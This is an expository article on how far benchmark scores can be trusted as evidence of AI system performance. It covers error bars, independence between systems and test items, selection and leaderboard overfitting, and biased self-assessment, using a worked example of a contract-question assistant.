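# Benchmarks built after the system: independence, diagnostic tests and validation evidence

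## What a benchmark score is evidence for

A benchmark is a set of test cases with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers of artificial intelligence use benchmarks to compare models, track progress between versions and find weaknesses. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, their review of about 110 critical papers, that companies may run benchmarks regularly while they develop a model. Regulators have also started to rely on the results. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, regulators will use benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models.

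A benchmark score measures how a system performed on the benchmark's test cases, but people usually want to know how it will perform on cases that nobody has tried yet. Inferring this from the score is justified only under conditions that cannot be checked from the score alone.

Here, the *system* is the model being tested, along with any prompts, tools and surrounding code tested with it. An *item* is one test case, with an input, a *label* (the answer the benchmark treats as correct) and a grading rule. *Tuning* is any change developers make to the system in response to results, whether by training it, rewriting a prompt, fixing a bug or choosing among versions. The *target population* is the full set of cases that a claim about the system covers.

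Suppose a team builds an assistant that answers lawyers' questions about contracts they upload, such as when a lease or supply agreement ends or who pays for repairs. After tuning the assistant for three months, the team writes 200 questions about contracts to test it. The assistant answers 164 correctly, and the team reports an accuracy of 82%. The target population is all the questions that lawyers will ask the assistant about their own contracts.

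### The error bar and what it assumes

Suppose for the moment that somebody had drawn the 200 questions at random from that population. Each question then has the same chance *p* of getting a correct answer, where *p* is the assistant's accuracy across the whole population. Score a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The variance of a single score is *p*(1 − *p*), and the variance of the average of *n* independent scores is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The square root of that is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the reported score and *p*:

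SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

Since *p* is unknown, we use the observed score in its place. For a score of 82% on 200 items, the standard error is √(0.82 × 0.18 / 200), or 2.7 percentage points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies this calculation to language models and takes 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score as the 95% interval. For the contract assistant, the interval is about 5 points each way, from 77% to 87%.

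That is not unusually wide. HumanEval, a well-known test of Python coding, has 164 items, so a system that scored 82% on it would have a margin of error of nearly 6 points. Halving the error takes four times as many items. The error also makes rankings less reliable. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such calculations, re-analyses a public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models on the leaderboard are not statistically significant.

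The interval can also be too narrow, because questions often come in groups. If the team wrote ten questions on each of 20 contracts, an assistant that misreads one contract may get all ten wrong. In the extreme case, where it gets all the questions on a contract either right or wrong, the team has 20 independent observations instead of 200, and the margin grows from 5 points to 17. Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Accounting for the grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 points to 1.34.

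All of this depends on the initial assumption that the questions are a random draw. Miller states this assumption openly, treating the questions as a sample from a larger, unseen "super-population". *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, summarizes *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) and names two quantities that a score might describe. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on the broader universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the possibility that other questions could have been drawn. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

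That definition depends on what "similar" means. The contract team can use statistics to generalize from its 200 questions to the population they came from, which is the questions this team would write after three months of watching this assistant. The standard error does not measure whether those questions resemble what lawyers ask.

### Independence in both directions

The formula requires *independence*, meaning that the system and the items, labels and grading do not depend on each other. The system would have been the same if other items had been drawn, and the items, labels and grading would have been the same if the system had answered differently.

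The timeline below shows the contract assistant going through three months of tuning in three different ways.

| When | The system depends on the items | The items depend on the system | Neither depends on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | The team writes 200 questions. | The team starts tuning. No test questions exist. | An outside lawyer draws 200 questions at random from clients' real queries, writes the answers and keeps both. |
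| Weeks 2 to 13 | Every Friday the team runs the 200 questions and keeps whichever changes raised the score. | The team reads the assistant's mistakes and fixes what it can. | The team tunes on other questions and never sees the lawyer's. |
| Week 14 | The team reports the score on the same 200 questions. | The team writes 200 questions and reports the score. | The lawyer runs the assistant once and reports the score. |

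A team that tests its system on the same questions every Friday ends up with the version that does well on those questions, partly through real improvement and partly through luck. The gains from luck do not carry over to new contracts.

The team that writes its questions in week 14, as in the running example, avoids this problem but has a different one. Suppose it often saw the assistant make mistakes during tuning on amended clauses, where a later document changes the terms of an earlier one, and so devotes 40 of the 200 questions to them. The assistant answers 20 of these correctly and 144 of the other 160, which gives the 164 correct answers in the report. If amended clauses come up in one of every twenty questions that lawyers ask, the assistant's accuracy on the target population is 88%. If they come up in half, it is 70%. The interval of 77% to 87% contains neither figure. Writing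 another 2,000 questions in the same proportions would narrow the interval around 82% without moving it towards either figure.

The team might equally have avoided amended clauses, or included only the kinds it had already fixed the system to handle, which would have made the score too high. An outsider cannot tell from the score alone which of these happened. This is a *post-hoc benchmark*, meaning that people who knew how the system behaved decided its items, labels or grading after the tuning.

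A benchmark's independence depends less on when it was built than on what the people building it knew about the system. The outside lawyer could have drawn the questions in week 14 and they would have been just as independent, provided that the lawyer had not seen the assistant at work and had no say in its tuning. Conversely, questions drawn in week 1 lose their independence if someone settles the doubtful labels in week 14 while looking at the assistant's answers.

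An independent sample can still be unrepresentative. If the lawyer had drawn all 200 questions from shipping contracts, the questions and the system would have been independent of each other, but the score would be weak evidence of how well the system handles leases.

### Two meanings of "validation"

"Validation" is the usual word for confirming that a system works, but it is misleading in this field because machine learning uses it for something close to the opposite.

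In machine learning, a *validation set* is the data developers use to choose between versions of a system. They train several versions, score each on the validation set and keep the one that does best, so these items have already influenced the system by the time anyone reports a score.

In engineering, validation means confirming by objective evidence that a product meets the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". The conditions of use can be real or simulated. This definition is from *validation* (2024), an entry in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary. Its wording goes back to the 2015 edition of ISO 9000, the international vocabulary of quality management. ISO's *Quality management* (2026) has since replaced that edition.

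Medical regulators see both meanings of "validation" in the same paperwork. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before they go on sale, published draft guidance on devices that contain AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). In it, the agency notes that AI developers often use "validation" to mean data curation or model tuning, and asks manufacturers not to do so in their submissions. It counts training, tuning and the checks that go with tuning as "development", and keeps "validation" for evidence that the device consistently does what its intended use requires. The guidance is still a draft, but finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor (2026), *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

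EU lawmakers, by contrast, kept the machine-learning meaning of "validation". The European Commission's *Article 3*, which lists the AI Act's definitions, defines validation data as data for evaluating a trained system and "for tuning its non-learnable parameters and its learning process". Non-learnable parameters are settings that people choose and the model does not learn. Validation data may be part of the training data. Confirmation relies on "testing data", which provide an "independent evaluation" of the system before it goes on the market or into service. A European provider would therefore use "testing" for what an American device maker would call validation.

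The definition of testing data nearly covers what is needed to support a claim about unseen cases, but the list doesn't define "independent". A provider could take the word to mean only that the test data are separate from the training data. The contract team's 200 questions would then qualify because the assistant never trained on them, even though they would not qualify under the two-way definition above.

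Any item that exposes a fault helps diagnose where and how a system fails, whatever the item's author knew about the system. Validating the system means supporting a claim about cases that nobody has tried, which requires items drawn from the target population without regard to the system, so that an unfavorable result is possible.

Results of the latter sort are *validation evidence*. A validation set, despite its name, does not supply such evidence for the version it helped to choose. The 200 contract questions may still make an excellent *diagnostic test*, which finds and locates faults, with 40 of them aimed at the clauses the assistant handles worst. Over-sampling those clauses helps with repairs but makes the average score misleading, which is part of the reason that finding faults cannot validate the assistant.

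### How often benchmark papers make their case

Even a perfectly independent test can measure the wrong thing. Such a test lacks *construct validity*, the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability the test is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the concept for tests of things nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how often benchmark builders argue for this. They selected 445 papers that introduced a language-model benchmark or substantially changed an existing one, from 46,114 published at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine specialists then answered a fixed list of questions about the papers.

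Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its authors said it did, and the reviewers counted even a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The standard error assumes that a benchmark's items were drawn at random, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their items, and 7.0% used nothing else. Another 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to obtain. For most published benchmarks, then, the assumption does not describe how the items were chosen. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.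 The sample is skewed even though no one chose those numbers with a language model in mind.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, misreadings would have to fall very heavily in one direction for the true figure to be a majority rather than 17%. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside conferences, and everything after 2024.

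Bean and colleagues warn that when a whole field works at raising its scores on one popular benchmark, its methods come to fit that benchmark, much as they would fit a validation set after repeated use. The systems then depend on the items through the work of many teams over several years. Bean and colleagues also recommend that benchmark builders study the errors models make and consider revising the benchmark if those errors come from something other than the ability being tested, such as a fussy answer format. This is good advice for construct validity, but it makes the items depend on how particular models answered, so the benchmark loses some independence from those models.

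## When the system is chosen by its score on the benchmark

The contract team that ran the same 200 questions every Friday got a score that was partly luck. The amount of luck in such a score depends on how many versions the team tries, how many questions it uses and how similarly the versions behave.

### The best of 50 versions

Suppose the contract team makes 50 versions of its assistant by rewording the prompt, and every version would still answer 70% of lawyers' questions correctly. The team runs all 50 on 200 questions that an outsider drew at random.

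The standard error of each score is √(0.70 × 0.30 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points. Most versions will therefore score between 67% and 73%, but the team keeps the one with the highest score. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of 50 scores is on average 2.25 standard errors above the true value, so the winner should score about 77%. The usual 95% interval around that score runs from 71% to 83%, which excludes the true value of 70%.

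Independent errors are unrealistic here, because versions of one assistant tend to fail on the same questions. If the outsider happened to draw easy questions, all 50 scores go up together, which gives no version an advantage over the others. Only the luck that the versions do not share can decide the winner. If the scores of any two versions have a correlation of ρ, the expected score of the winner is

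*p* + √(1 − ρ) × *m* × SE

where *p* is the true accuracy and *m* is the average height of the highest of *k* draws from a standard bell curve (2.25 when *k* is 50). At a correlation of 0.8, the square root is 0.45. The inflation falls from 7.3 points to 3.3, and the winner should score about 73%. The shared luck is still in that score as well, and may push it up or down by another few points.

| Versions tried | *m* | Expected top score, independent errors | Expected top score, correlation of 0.8 |
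|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 71.8% | 70.8% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 75.0% | 72.2% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 77.3% | 73.3% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 80.5% | 74.7% |

Different systems' scores can be highly correlated. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied a contest on Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions. When they split the test data in different ways, the scores of the 50 best entries mostly rose and fell together. They attributed this to the entries using related methods that failed on roughly the same items.

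In practice, versions also differ in quality, so the top scorer's lead is partly real and partly luck. Suppose the true accuracies of the 50 versions are spread around 70% with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, the same as the standard error, and the errors are independent. The winner should then score about 80%, and half of its 10-point lead over the average is real. The team was right to pick that version, but its true accuracy is about 75%, so reporting 80% would overstate it. To get an unbiased estimate, the team can run only the winner on new questions.

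### Feedback from earlier scores

In that example, the team wrote all 50 versions before it saw any scores. This matters, because there is then a guarantee about how wrong the scores can be. For *k* versions and *n* randomly drawn items, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, says that the chance of any score being off by more than ε is at most

2*k* × exp(−2ε²*n*)

To be 95% sure that every score is within 5 points of its true value, the team needs about 740 items for one version, 1,520 for 50 versions and 3,500 for a million. The number of items, *n*, only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of versions, *k*. Hardt (2017) gives the same result in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, where the largest error is of the order of √(log *k* / *n*).

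Developers seldom work this way. One Friday the contract team sees that adding a glossary to the prompt raised the score, so it keeps the glossary and builds the next version from there. That version depends on the last score, and therefore on the 200 questions the outsider happened to draw. With other questions, the team would have built a different version.

The guarantee covers only a list of versions fixed in advance, and the team no longer has one. It would have to cover every version the team might have built after every possible run of scores. A test of 200 items can return 201 different scores, so there are up to 40,401 possible histories after two rounds and about 10²³ after ten. The logarithm of that number grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so by this argument the size of the test must too. Adding carefully chosen noise to the scores reduces the required size, but the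 best general method that Hardt describes still needs a test that grows with √*k*. For 10,000 versions, √*k* is 100 and the natural logarithm of *k* is about 9.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how damaging it can be to choose a system by its benchmark score. They generated a training set and a test set of 10,000 cases each. Each case had 10,000 random numbers as attributes and a label decided by a coin flip. The attributes couldn't predict the label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

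A simulated analyst then looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both the training and test sets, kept the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set, and classified each case by a vote among them. This classifier scored over 63% on the test set. With 10,000 items the standard error is half a point, and the best of 10,000 random guessers would score about 52%. Voting raised the score far more because each attribute slightly matched chance patterns in the test set, and the vote combined 500 of these small effects. A team does something similar when it combines dozens of small changes that each seemed to help on the benchmark.

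Dwork and colleagues proposed that the analyst query the test set only through an algorithm. If a classifier's training and test scores roughly agree, the algorithm reports only that they do. If they disagree, it returns the test score with some noise added. In the coin-flip experiment, this method prevented the false 63% score.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt worked on the same problem for competition leaderboards. Kaggle scored entries on some of the test items for a public leaderboard and used the rest for the final ranking. Contestants could change their entries after seeing their public scores and submit again, although Kaggle limited how often.

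Blum and Hardt showed what was wrong with this by designing an attack that requires no machine learning. The attacker submits many lists of random yes-or-no answers, keeps the lists that score at least 50%, and then submits the majority answer from those lists for each item. This final submission scores well on the public leaderboard but no better than chance on the items the leaderboard doesn't use. Its public score's lead over chance grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so four times as many submissions double the lead.

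The Ladder reveals less by showing a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeating the previous best. If the margin is 2 points and the previous best is 78%, an entry that scores 79% gets back "78%", and one that scores 82% gets back "82%". Because each increase must be at least 2 points, the displayed score can rise at most 50 times, however many entries the contestant submits. Every other submission reveals only that it was not a clear improvement. This leaves far fewer possible histories, so the error again depends only on the logarithm of *k*. Blum and Hardt proved that it is at most of the order of (log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3). Because of the cube root, the Ladder needs more items than a list of versions fixed in advance would, but it doesn't limit the number of submissions.

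The rule also tracks only the best entry so far and gives no estimate for the rest, which is usually enough for a competition. Blum and Hardt re-scored 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality with a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. Only a few of the top ten places changed, and those changes were between entries whose scores did not differ significantly. Contestants had hardly overfitted, so the re-scoring shows that the Ladder does little harm to a leaderboard with little overfitting. The evidence that it protects a leaderboard against overfitting comes from the proof and from simulated attacks.

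Later work found weaknesses in the Ladder. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed to keep the error low grows in proportion to the number of accounts one contestant holds. Hardt found an attack that strongly biases the original Ladder, and designed a version that withstands it by adding noise.

Blum and Hardt also thought the Ladder might explain why reusing a test set sometimes does little harm. Researchers are effectively following the Ladder's rule by hand if they look at the test score only to see whether their latest version clearly beats the previous best.

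### How much reuse has cost in practice

The best-known check on this comes from image recognition. For years, researchers had been tuning classifiers against the same test sets from CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has photographs in a thousand. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets for both, following the original procedures closely, and ran existing classifiers on them.

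Accuracy on the new test sets was 3% to 15% lower for CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% lower for ImageNet. The new images were probably somewhat harder, despite the team's efforts to match the old ones. This explains the drops better than years of overfitting does, because the later classifiers' progress was real. If they had owed their higher scores to luck with the old items, their lead should have shrunk on the new ones. Instead, every point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one, so the later classifiers lost less accuracy than the earlier ones.

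A meta-analysis of over a hundred Kaggle competitions also found little evidence of severe overfitting from ordinary use of the leaderboard (cited in Allouah and Duchi, 2026, *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*). The meta-analysis and the previous study both date from 2019, before language models and their leaderboards became a large business.

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) directly measured how much choosing hyperparameters by test score inflates results. Hyperparameters are settings that control training, such as how fast a model learns. Textbooks forbid choosing them this way, but the paper lists several well-known projects, including Google's language model BERT, that chose settings or saved versions of a model using the same data they reported results for. In many cases the official test labels were secret, so researchers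 used the validation set both to make these choices and to report results.

Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models, using eight model designs for each of five image and language tasks. They did 30 runs per design and tried 30 random settings in each run. From every run they picked one winner by validation score and another by test score, then compared the two winners' test scores.

Picking the winner by its test-set score raised the average score in all 40 combinations of design and task, by between 0.08 and 2.81 points. In 35 of them, the increase was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. That is only partly reassuring for someone who wants to know the true accuracy, because the noise between runs averages out, while this error always raises the score. For CIFAR-10, Fregonara and colleagues also tested the winners on a separate set of 2,000 images, where those picked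 on the test set did about as well as the other winners, as expected if their advantage was luck.

Eighteen of the 40 models moved up the rankings when their own settings were chosen on the test set and their rivals' were not. Only 2 moved up when all the models were tuned this way, because their scores rose by about the same amount. Each of the 2 traded places with a neighbour it was practically tied with, and the top model stayed the same on every task. CIFAR-10, one of the five tasks, adds little to this result because its models' scores were too far apart for tuning to reorder them.

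For comparing models, then, treating them equally matters more than avoiding selection on the benchmark. But these experiments used settings chosen at random, without regard to earlier scores. They tested the case where the team writes 50 prompts in advance, for which theory already predicts modest inflation, but not the case where each Friday's score shapes the next version. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that search methods that learn from earlier results could produce larger gaps.

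Commercial developers do respond to earlier results. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, looked for signs that this had distorted the developers' scores. They built a statistical model that places language models on a single scale of capability even if they were tested on different benchmarks. They then estimated capability twice, once from nine benchmarks that developers had "optimized for" and once from ten that they had not. All 19 dated from 2024 or later.

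Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group. The best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, so this difference equals about a fifth of a year of progress. It is not statistically significant, because random divisions of the benchmarks often gave differences as large, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37.

This is weak evidence that there is no effect. Ho and colleagues counted a benchmark as "optimized for" if any of eight AI companies had ever published a score on it. A company can publish a score without having tuned for the benchmark, or tune for it and publish nothing, and either would make the two groups look more alike. With only 19 benchmarks, the comparison could also miss a moderate effect. Google DeepMind, one of the eight companies, funded the work. Still, the result counts against the idea that published scores mostly reflect gaming, because an effect that large should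 have shown up even in a crude comparison.

### Many ways to be best

The Ladder and the habit it imitates protect a test set because clear new records are rare. Allouah and Duchi point out that this stops being true when a benchmark reports several scores and users weigh them differently.

Suppose a benchmark has two tasks and three models are submitted in turn. The first gets 10% of the items wrong on task one and 90% on task two. The second gets 40% wrong on each, and the third 90% and 10%. With equal weights, the second model sets a record by lowering the average error from 50% to 40%, and the third does not. But for a user who cares only about task two, the third model sets a record by lowering the error from 40% to 10%. Each model has been the best by some measure, so the leaderboard has revealed new information about the benchmark's items each time.

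Allouah and Duchi proved that the number of such records can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. If the number of criteria is fixed, the test only has to grow with the logarithm of *k*. Once that number is a large enough multiple of log *k*, the test has to grow with √*k*, which removes the advantage of tracking only the best model. This holds even if the leaderboard names the approximate winner and shows no scores.

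They also attacked saved results from four real language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. They took two existing models and built thousands of "routers", which send each question to one model or the other according to a random rule. Since the rules are random, a router that beats the others does so by luck. The attacker submits the routers, keeps those that look promising from the feedback and combines them by majority vote into a final router.

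Allouah and Duchi compared two kinds of leaderboard feedback. The first shows only new records in the average score. The second shows a router's score on every task, unless an earlier entry did at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. They then checked the results on questions the attacker had never used. The score gaps below are the 90th percentile, over 250 trials, of the largest difference between the published best score and the best score on the unused questions. A "false winner" is a final router that comes first on the reused questions but not on the unused ones.

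| Benchmark | Score gap, average only | Score gap, task scores | False winners, average only | False winners, task scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 3.9 points | 6.4 points | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 7.2 points | 10.5 points | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 2.0 points | 4.6 points | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 3.5 points | 11.9 points | 61.2% | 100% |

The final router did not come first on the unused questions in any trial. Requiring a margin, as the Ladder does, helped much less when the leaderboard showed task scores. On HELM Capabilities, with a margin of half a point, the share of false winners was 8.4% when the leaderboard showed only the average and 66.8% when it showed task scores.

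The attack used 32,768 random routers on three of the four benchmarks, and nobody develops a language model by submitting that many random routers. Allouah and Duchi say they do not know how often ordinary development runs into the problem. Their results still weaken the argument from experience, because the older evidence came mostly from benchmarks with a single headline score, whereas developers of language models usually see results for each task and care about many of them.

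### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Equal treatment kept the rankings stable in the experiments by Fregonara and colleagues, but it is hard to verify from outside. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether models are treated equally on Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard for language models. Visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings that adjust for the strength of each model's opponents.

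Singh and colleagues found that the site let some companies test several unreleased variants at once and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025 they identified 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

To see what a company could gain, they entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference is noise, but a company that can hide the lower rating can present the higher one as its result. They also entered two variants of a larger model, which got 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, though some of that difference may be real because the variants were not identical.

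The formula for the best of *k* versions roughly estimates the gain from testing 27 variants. If all were equally good, got as many votes as the identical copies and had 95% margins of 20 points, the best would score about 20 points too high. Correlation between the scores would reduce this only a little, because visitors ask each variant different questions and the errors are mostly independent. Singh and colleagues got larger gains from simulations, but they report conflicting figures of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. The experiment with identical copies is a better guide.

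The paper discloses that several of its authors, including the two lead authors, worked for Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing can be useful, since it lets developers try a model on real users without announcing it. A company that picks the variant voters like best is also partly picking a model that people prefer, which is what the site is meant to measure. But hiding the other scores is a problem, because a reader who sees one rating cannot tell whether it was the only attempt or the best of 27, and cannot correct for it. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score permanently and cap the number of private variants, for example at three per company.

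Taken together, the studies suggest that choosing a system by its score usually inflates the score by a few points but seldom reverses a clear ranking, as long as all the competitors had similar chances to tune. This finding applies to benchmarks such as ImageNet, but not to every benchmark. In these studies, the systems had no influence on which items were in the benchmark, although they may have been tuned or selected using those items. The team that rebuilt ImageNet could follow a collection procedure unrelated to the classifiers it was testing, and Fregonara and colleagues split their data at random.

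When developers write the items after tuning, the same checks can miss the problem. If the contract team wrote a second set of questions with the same share of amended clauses, the assistant would score about 82% again. The two scores would agree, but both could be far from its accuracy on the questions lawyers actually ask.

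## When the developers write the benchmark after tuning the system

The contract team devoted 40 of its 200 questions to amended clauses, and that choice alone could bias the score. A formula gives the size of such a bias.

### The size of the bias

Let *c*(*x*) be 1 if the system answers item *x* correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The system's true accuracy is the average of *c* over the target population, written E[*c*]. Suppose the developers include item *x* at *w*(*x*) times the rate at which it occurs in that population. With a weight of 2, items like *x* are twice as common in the benchmark as in real use, and with a weight of 0 they never appear. The weights average 1 across the population, since the benchmark's shares must add up to 100%. The expected score on the benchmark is E[*wc*], so

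reported score − true score = E[*wc*] − E[*w*]E[*c*] = Cov(*w*, *c*)

The bias is the covariance between the weights and the system's correctness. It is positive if the developers over-sample items the system gets right, and negative if they over-sample items it gets wrong. This holds even if every label is correct and no item has leaked into the training data.

Suppose lawyers ask the contract assistant three kinds of question. Some are lookups of a single fact, such as the date a lease ends. Others are comparisons between two clauses or contracts. The rest are about tables in scanned documents, which the assistant reads badly. The team writes its benchmark after tuning the assistant and compares it with a rival product.

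| Kind of question | Share of lawyers' questions | Share of the benchmark | Weight | Assistant | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups | 60% | 75% | 1.25 | 95% | 85% |
| Comparisons | 30% | 22% | 0.73 | 70% | 80% |
| Scanned tables | 10% | 3% | 0.30 | 30% | 65% |
| Accuracy on lawyers' questions | | | | 81.0% | 81.5% |
| Score on the benchmark | | | | 87.6% | 83.3% |

The rival is slightly better at the work lawyers need done, but the assistant scores more than 4 points higher on the benchmark. The mix of questions adds 6.6 points to the assistant's score and only 1.8 to the rival's, whose accuracy varies less from one kind of question to another. A system equally accurate on every kind of question would get the same score from any mix. With 1,000 questions in these proportions, the assistant's false lead would usually be statistically significant.

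An outsider who guessed the mix of questions wrongly would also get a biased score, but would have no particular reason to err in the assistant's favor. The team knows that the assistant struggles with scans, and any reluctance to write questions about them raises the score.

If developers publish the score for each kind of question, readers can weight the scores by their own mix of questions. This does not remove the bias, because the choice of questions within each kind can also be skewed. A team that includes the right number of scanned tables but picks the cleanest scans will still overstate how well the assistant reads them.

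### How knowledge of the system gets into a benchmark

A team can arrive at a mix like 75/22/3 without intending to mislead. It may start from the assistant's list of features and write questions for each one. If support for scanned documents is still experimental, three questions in a hundred may seem more than enough. The benchmark then covers what the assistant does, which is narrower than what lawyers need. In *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research*, Boulesteix (2015) warns statisticians about the same problem when they test a method on simulated data, because data that exactly fit the method's assumptions will favor it.

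Teams also tend to take a benchmark's categories from their own error analysis. During tuning, the contract team grouped the assistant's mistakes by type and fixed the types it could. If the benchmark uses those types as its categories, it will have many questions about problems the team has solved and none about problems the team never noticed.

Revising questions after a trial run introduces a less obvious bias. Suppose the assistant and the rival are equally good, each answering 80% of clear questions correctly and half of the ambiguous ones. A draft of 200 questions contains 20 ambiguous ones, so both systems should score 77%. The team reviews the 46 questions its assistant failed and deletes the 10 that are ambiguous. It has no reason to review the other 10 ambiguous questions, which the assistant happened to get right. On the remaining 190 questions, the assistant scores 81%. The rival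 scores 78% because it gets about half of the remaining ambiguous questions wrong. Every deletion was justified, but the scores of two equally good systems now differ by almost 3 points. Some benchmark builders go further and filter items automatically based on models' answers.

The choice of metric changes what counts as correct. If the contract team gives half credit for citing the right page with the wrong figure, an assistant that is good at finding pages ranks higher. Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky (2011), in *The self-assessment trap*, observed that most computational biology papers that reported the best performance used only one or two metrics. When papers used more than two, most methods did not come first on all of them.

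Finally, developers spend far more time tuning their own system than setting up its rivals. Fregonara and colleagues' experiments showed how much this affects rankings, even when the test data come from a random split. The habit is common. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes a survey by McGreivy and Hakim of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain equations faster than standard numerical methods. In 60 of them, the reported performance of the standard methods was too low. The paper also describes a 2025 attempt to replicate seven papers in which reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, had seemed to improve language models' reasoning. The replicators did not find the improvements, because the papers had "significantly underreported" how well the models did before the training.

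### What happens when others run the comparison

Norel and colleagues wrote that computational biology journals required anyone proposing a method to compare it with existing ones, which made the authors "judge, jury and executioner". They surveyed 57 papers in which authors assessed their own methods and found none that reported its method as good but not the best.

Simply Statistics' *The self-assessment trap* (2011) describes a genomics meeting where several speakers presented software for matching short stretches of DNA to a genome. Each speaker's table ranked the speaker's own program first and a program called Bowtie second. The statistician who wrote the post concluded that Bowtie was the best. The speakers had no stake in how Bowtie compared with their other competitors, so those comparisons were more believable than the first-place rankings they gave their own programs.

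Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, searched 5,100 articles published in seven journals between 2010 and 2012 for those on classification, in which a program learns to sort cases into categories. They found 55 that compared at least two methods on real data. Forty-three of these introduced a new method, and none concluded that it was worse than the existing ones. The other 12 only compared existing methods, and 5 of those named no clear winner.

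This is weaker evidence than it looks. Only about a third of the 43 papers claimed that the new method was more accurate in general. The rest said it was about as accurate as its rivals, often with another advantage such as speed. Failed methods also tend to go unpublished. Boulesteix and colleagues imagine ten teams with the same bad idea. Eight get disappointing results and drop it, the ninth gets a lucky result, and the tenth adjusts the method until it beats its rivals. If only the last two publish, the literature would contain no failures even if all ten teams had chosen their test data fairly.

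A better check is a comparison of the same two methods by people with no stake in either. Boulesteix and colleagues call a comparison study *neutral* if its main purpose is the comparison and not a new method, its authors are reasonably impartial, and they choose the methods, data and metrics on rational grounds. Someone who published one of the competing methods six months earlier may not be impartial enough to conduct such a study.

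Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, ran this check on methods for cleaning up raw data from a chip used to study chemical marks on DNA. They collected 27 studies and looked for pairs of methods that appeared both in the paper introducing the newer one and in at least one later study by people who had developed neither. Some of the later studies were dedicated comparisons. Others introduced a third method, and Buchka and colleagues treated these studies as neutral about the first two, much as the statistician had treated the speakers' tables as neutral about Bowtie.

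| Unit of comparison | Newer method wins, introducing papers | Newer method wins, neutral studies |
|---|---|---|
| Whole papers | 94.7% (18 of 19) | 64.3% (49.5 of 77) |
| Separate tests within papers | 83.2% (136.5 of 164) | 61.2% (408.5 of 667) |

Ties count as half a win. The gap is smaller for separate tests because authors often admit that their method loses on some of them while ranking it first overall.

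These figures have no confidence intervals because the comparisons overlap too much for the standard calculations. The person who extracted the results knew which papers were neutral and expected the newer methods to do better in the others. Some of the new methods probably won at first because their authors had tuned them on the same data, as in the previous section, and others because only the winners got published. So the 30-point difference for whole papers doesn't measure how much authors bias their tests toward their own methods.

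In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) tried to find out which part of the evaluation causes this optimism. They took two pairs of papers, each pair proposing different methods for the same task, and tested each method with the data, competing methods and metrics from the other paper in its pair. Three of the four methods did worse. Changing the data had the largest effect.

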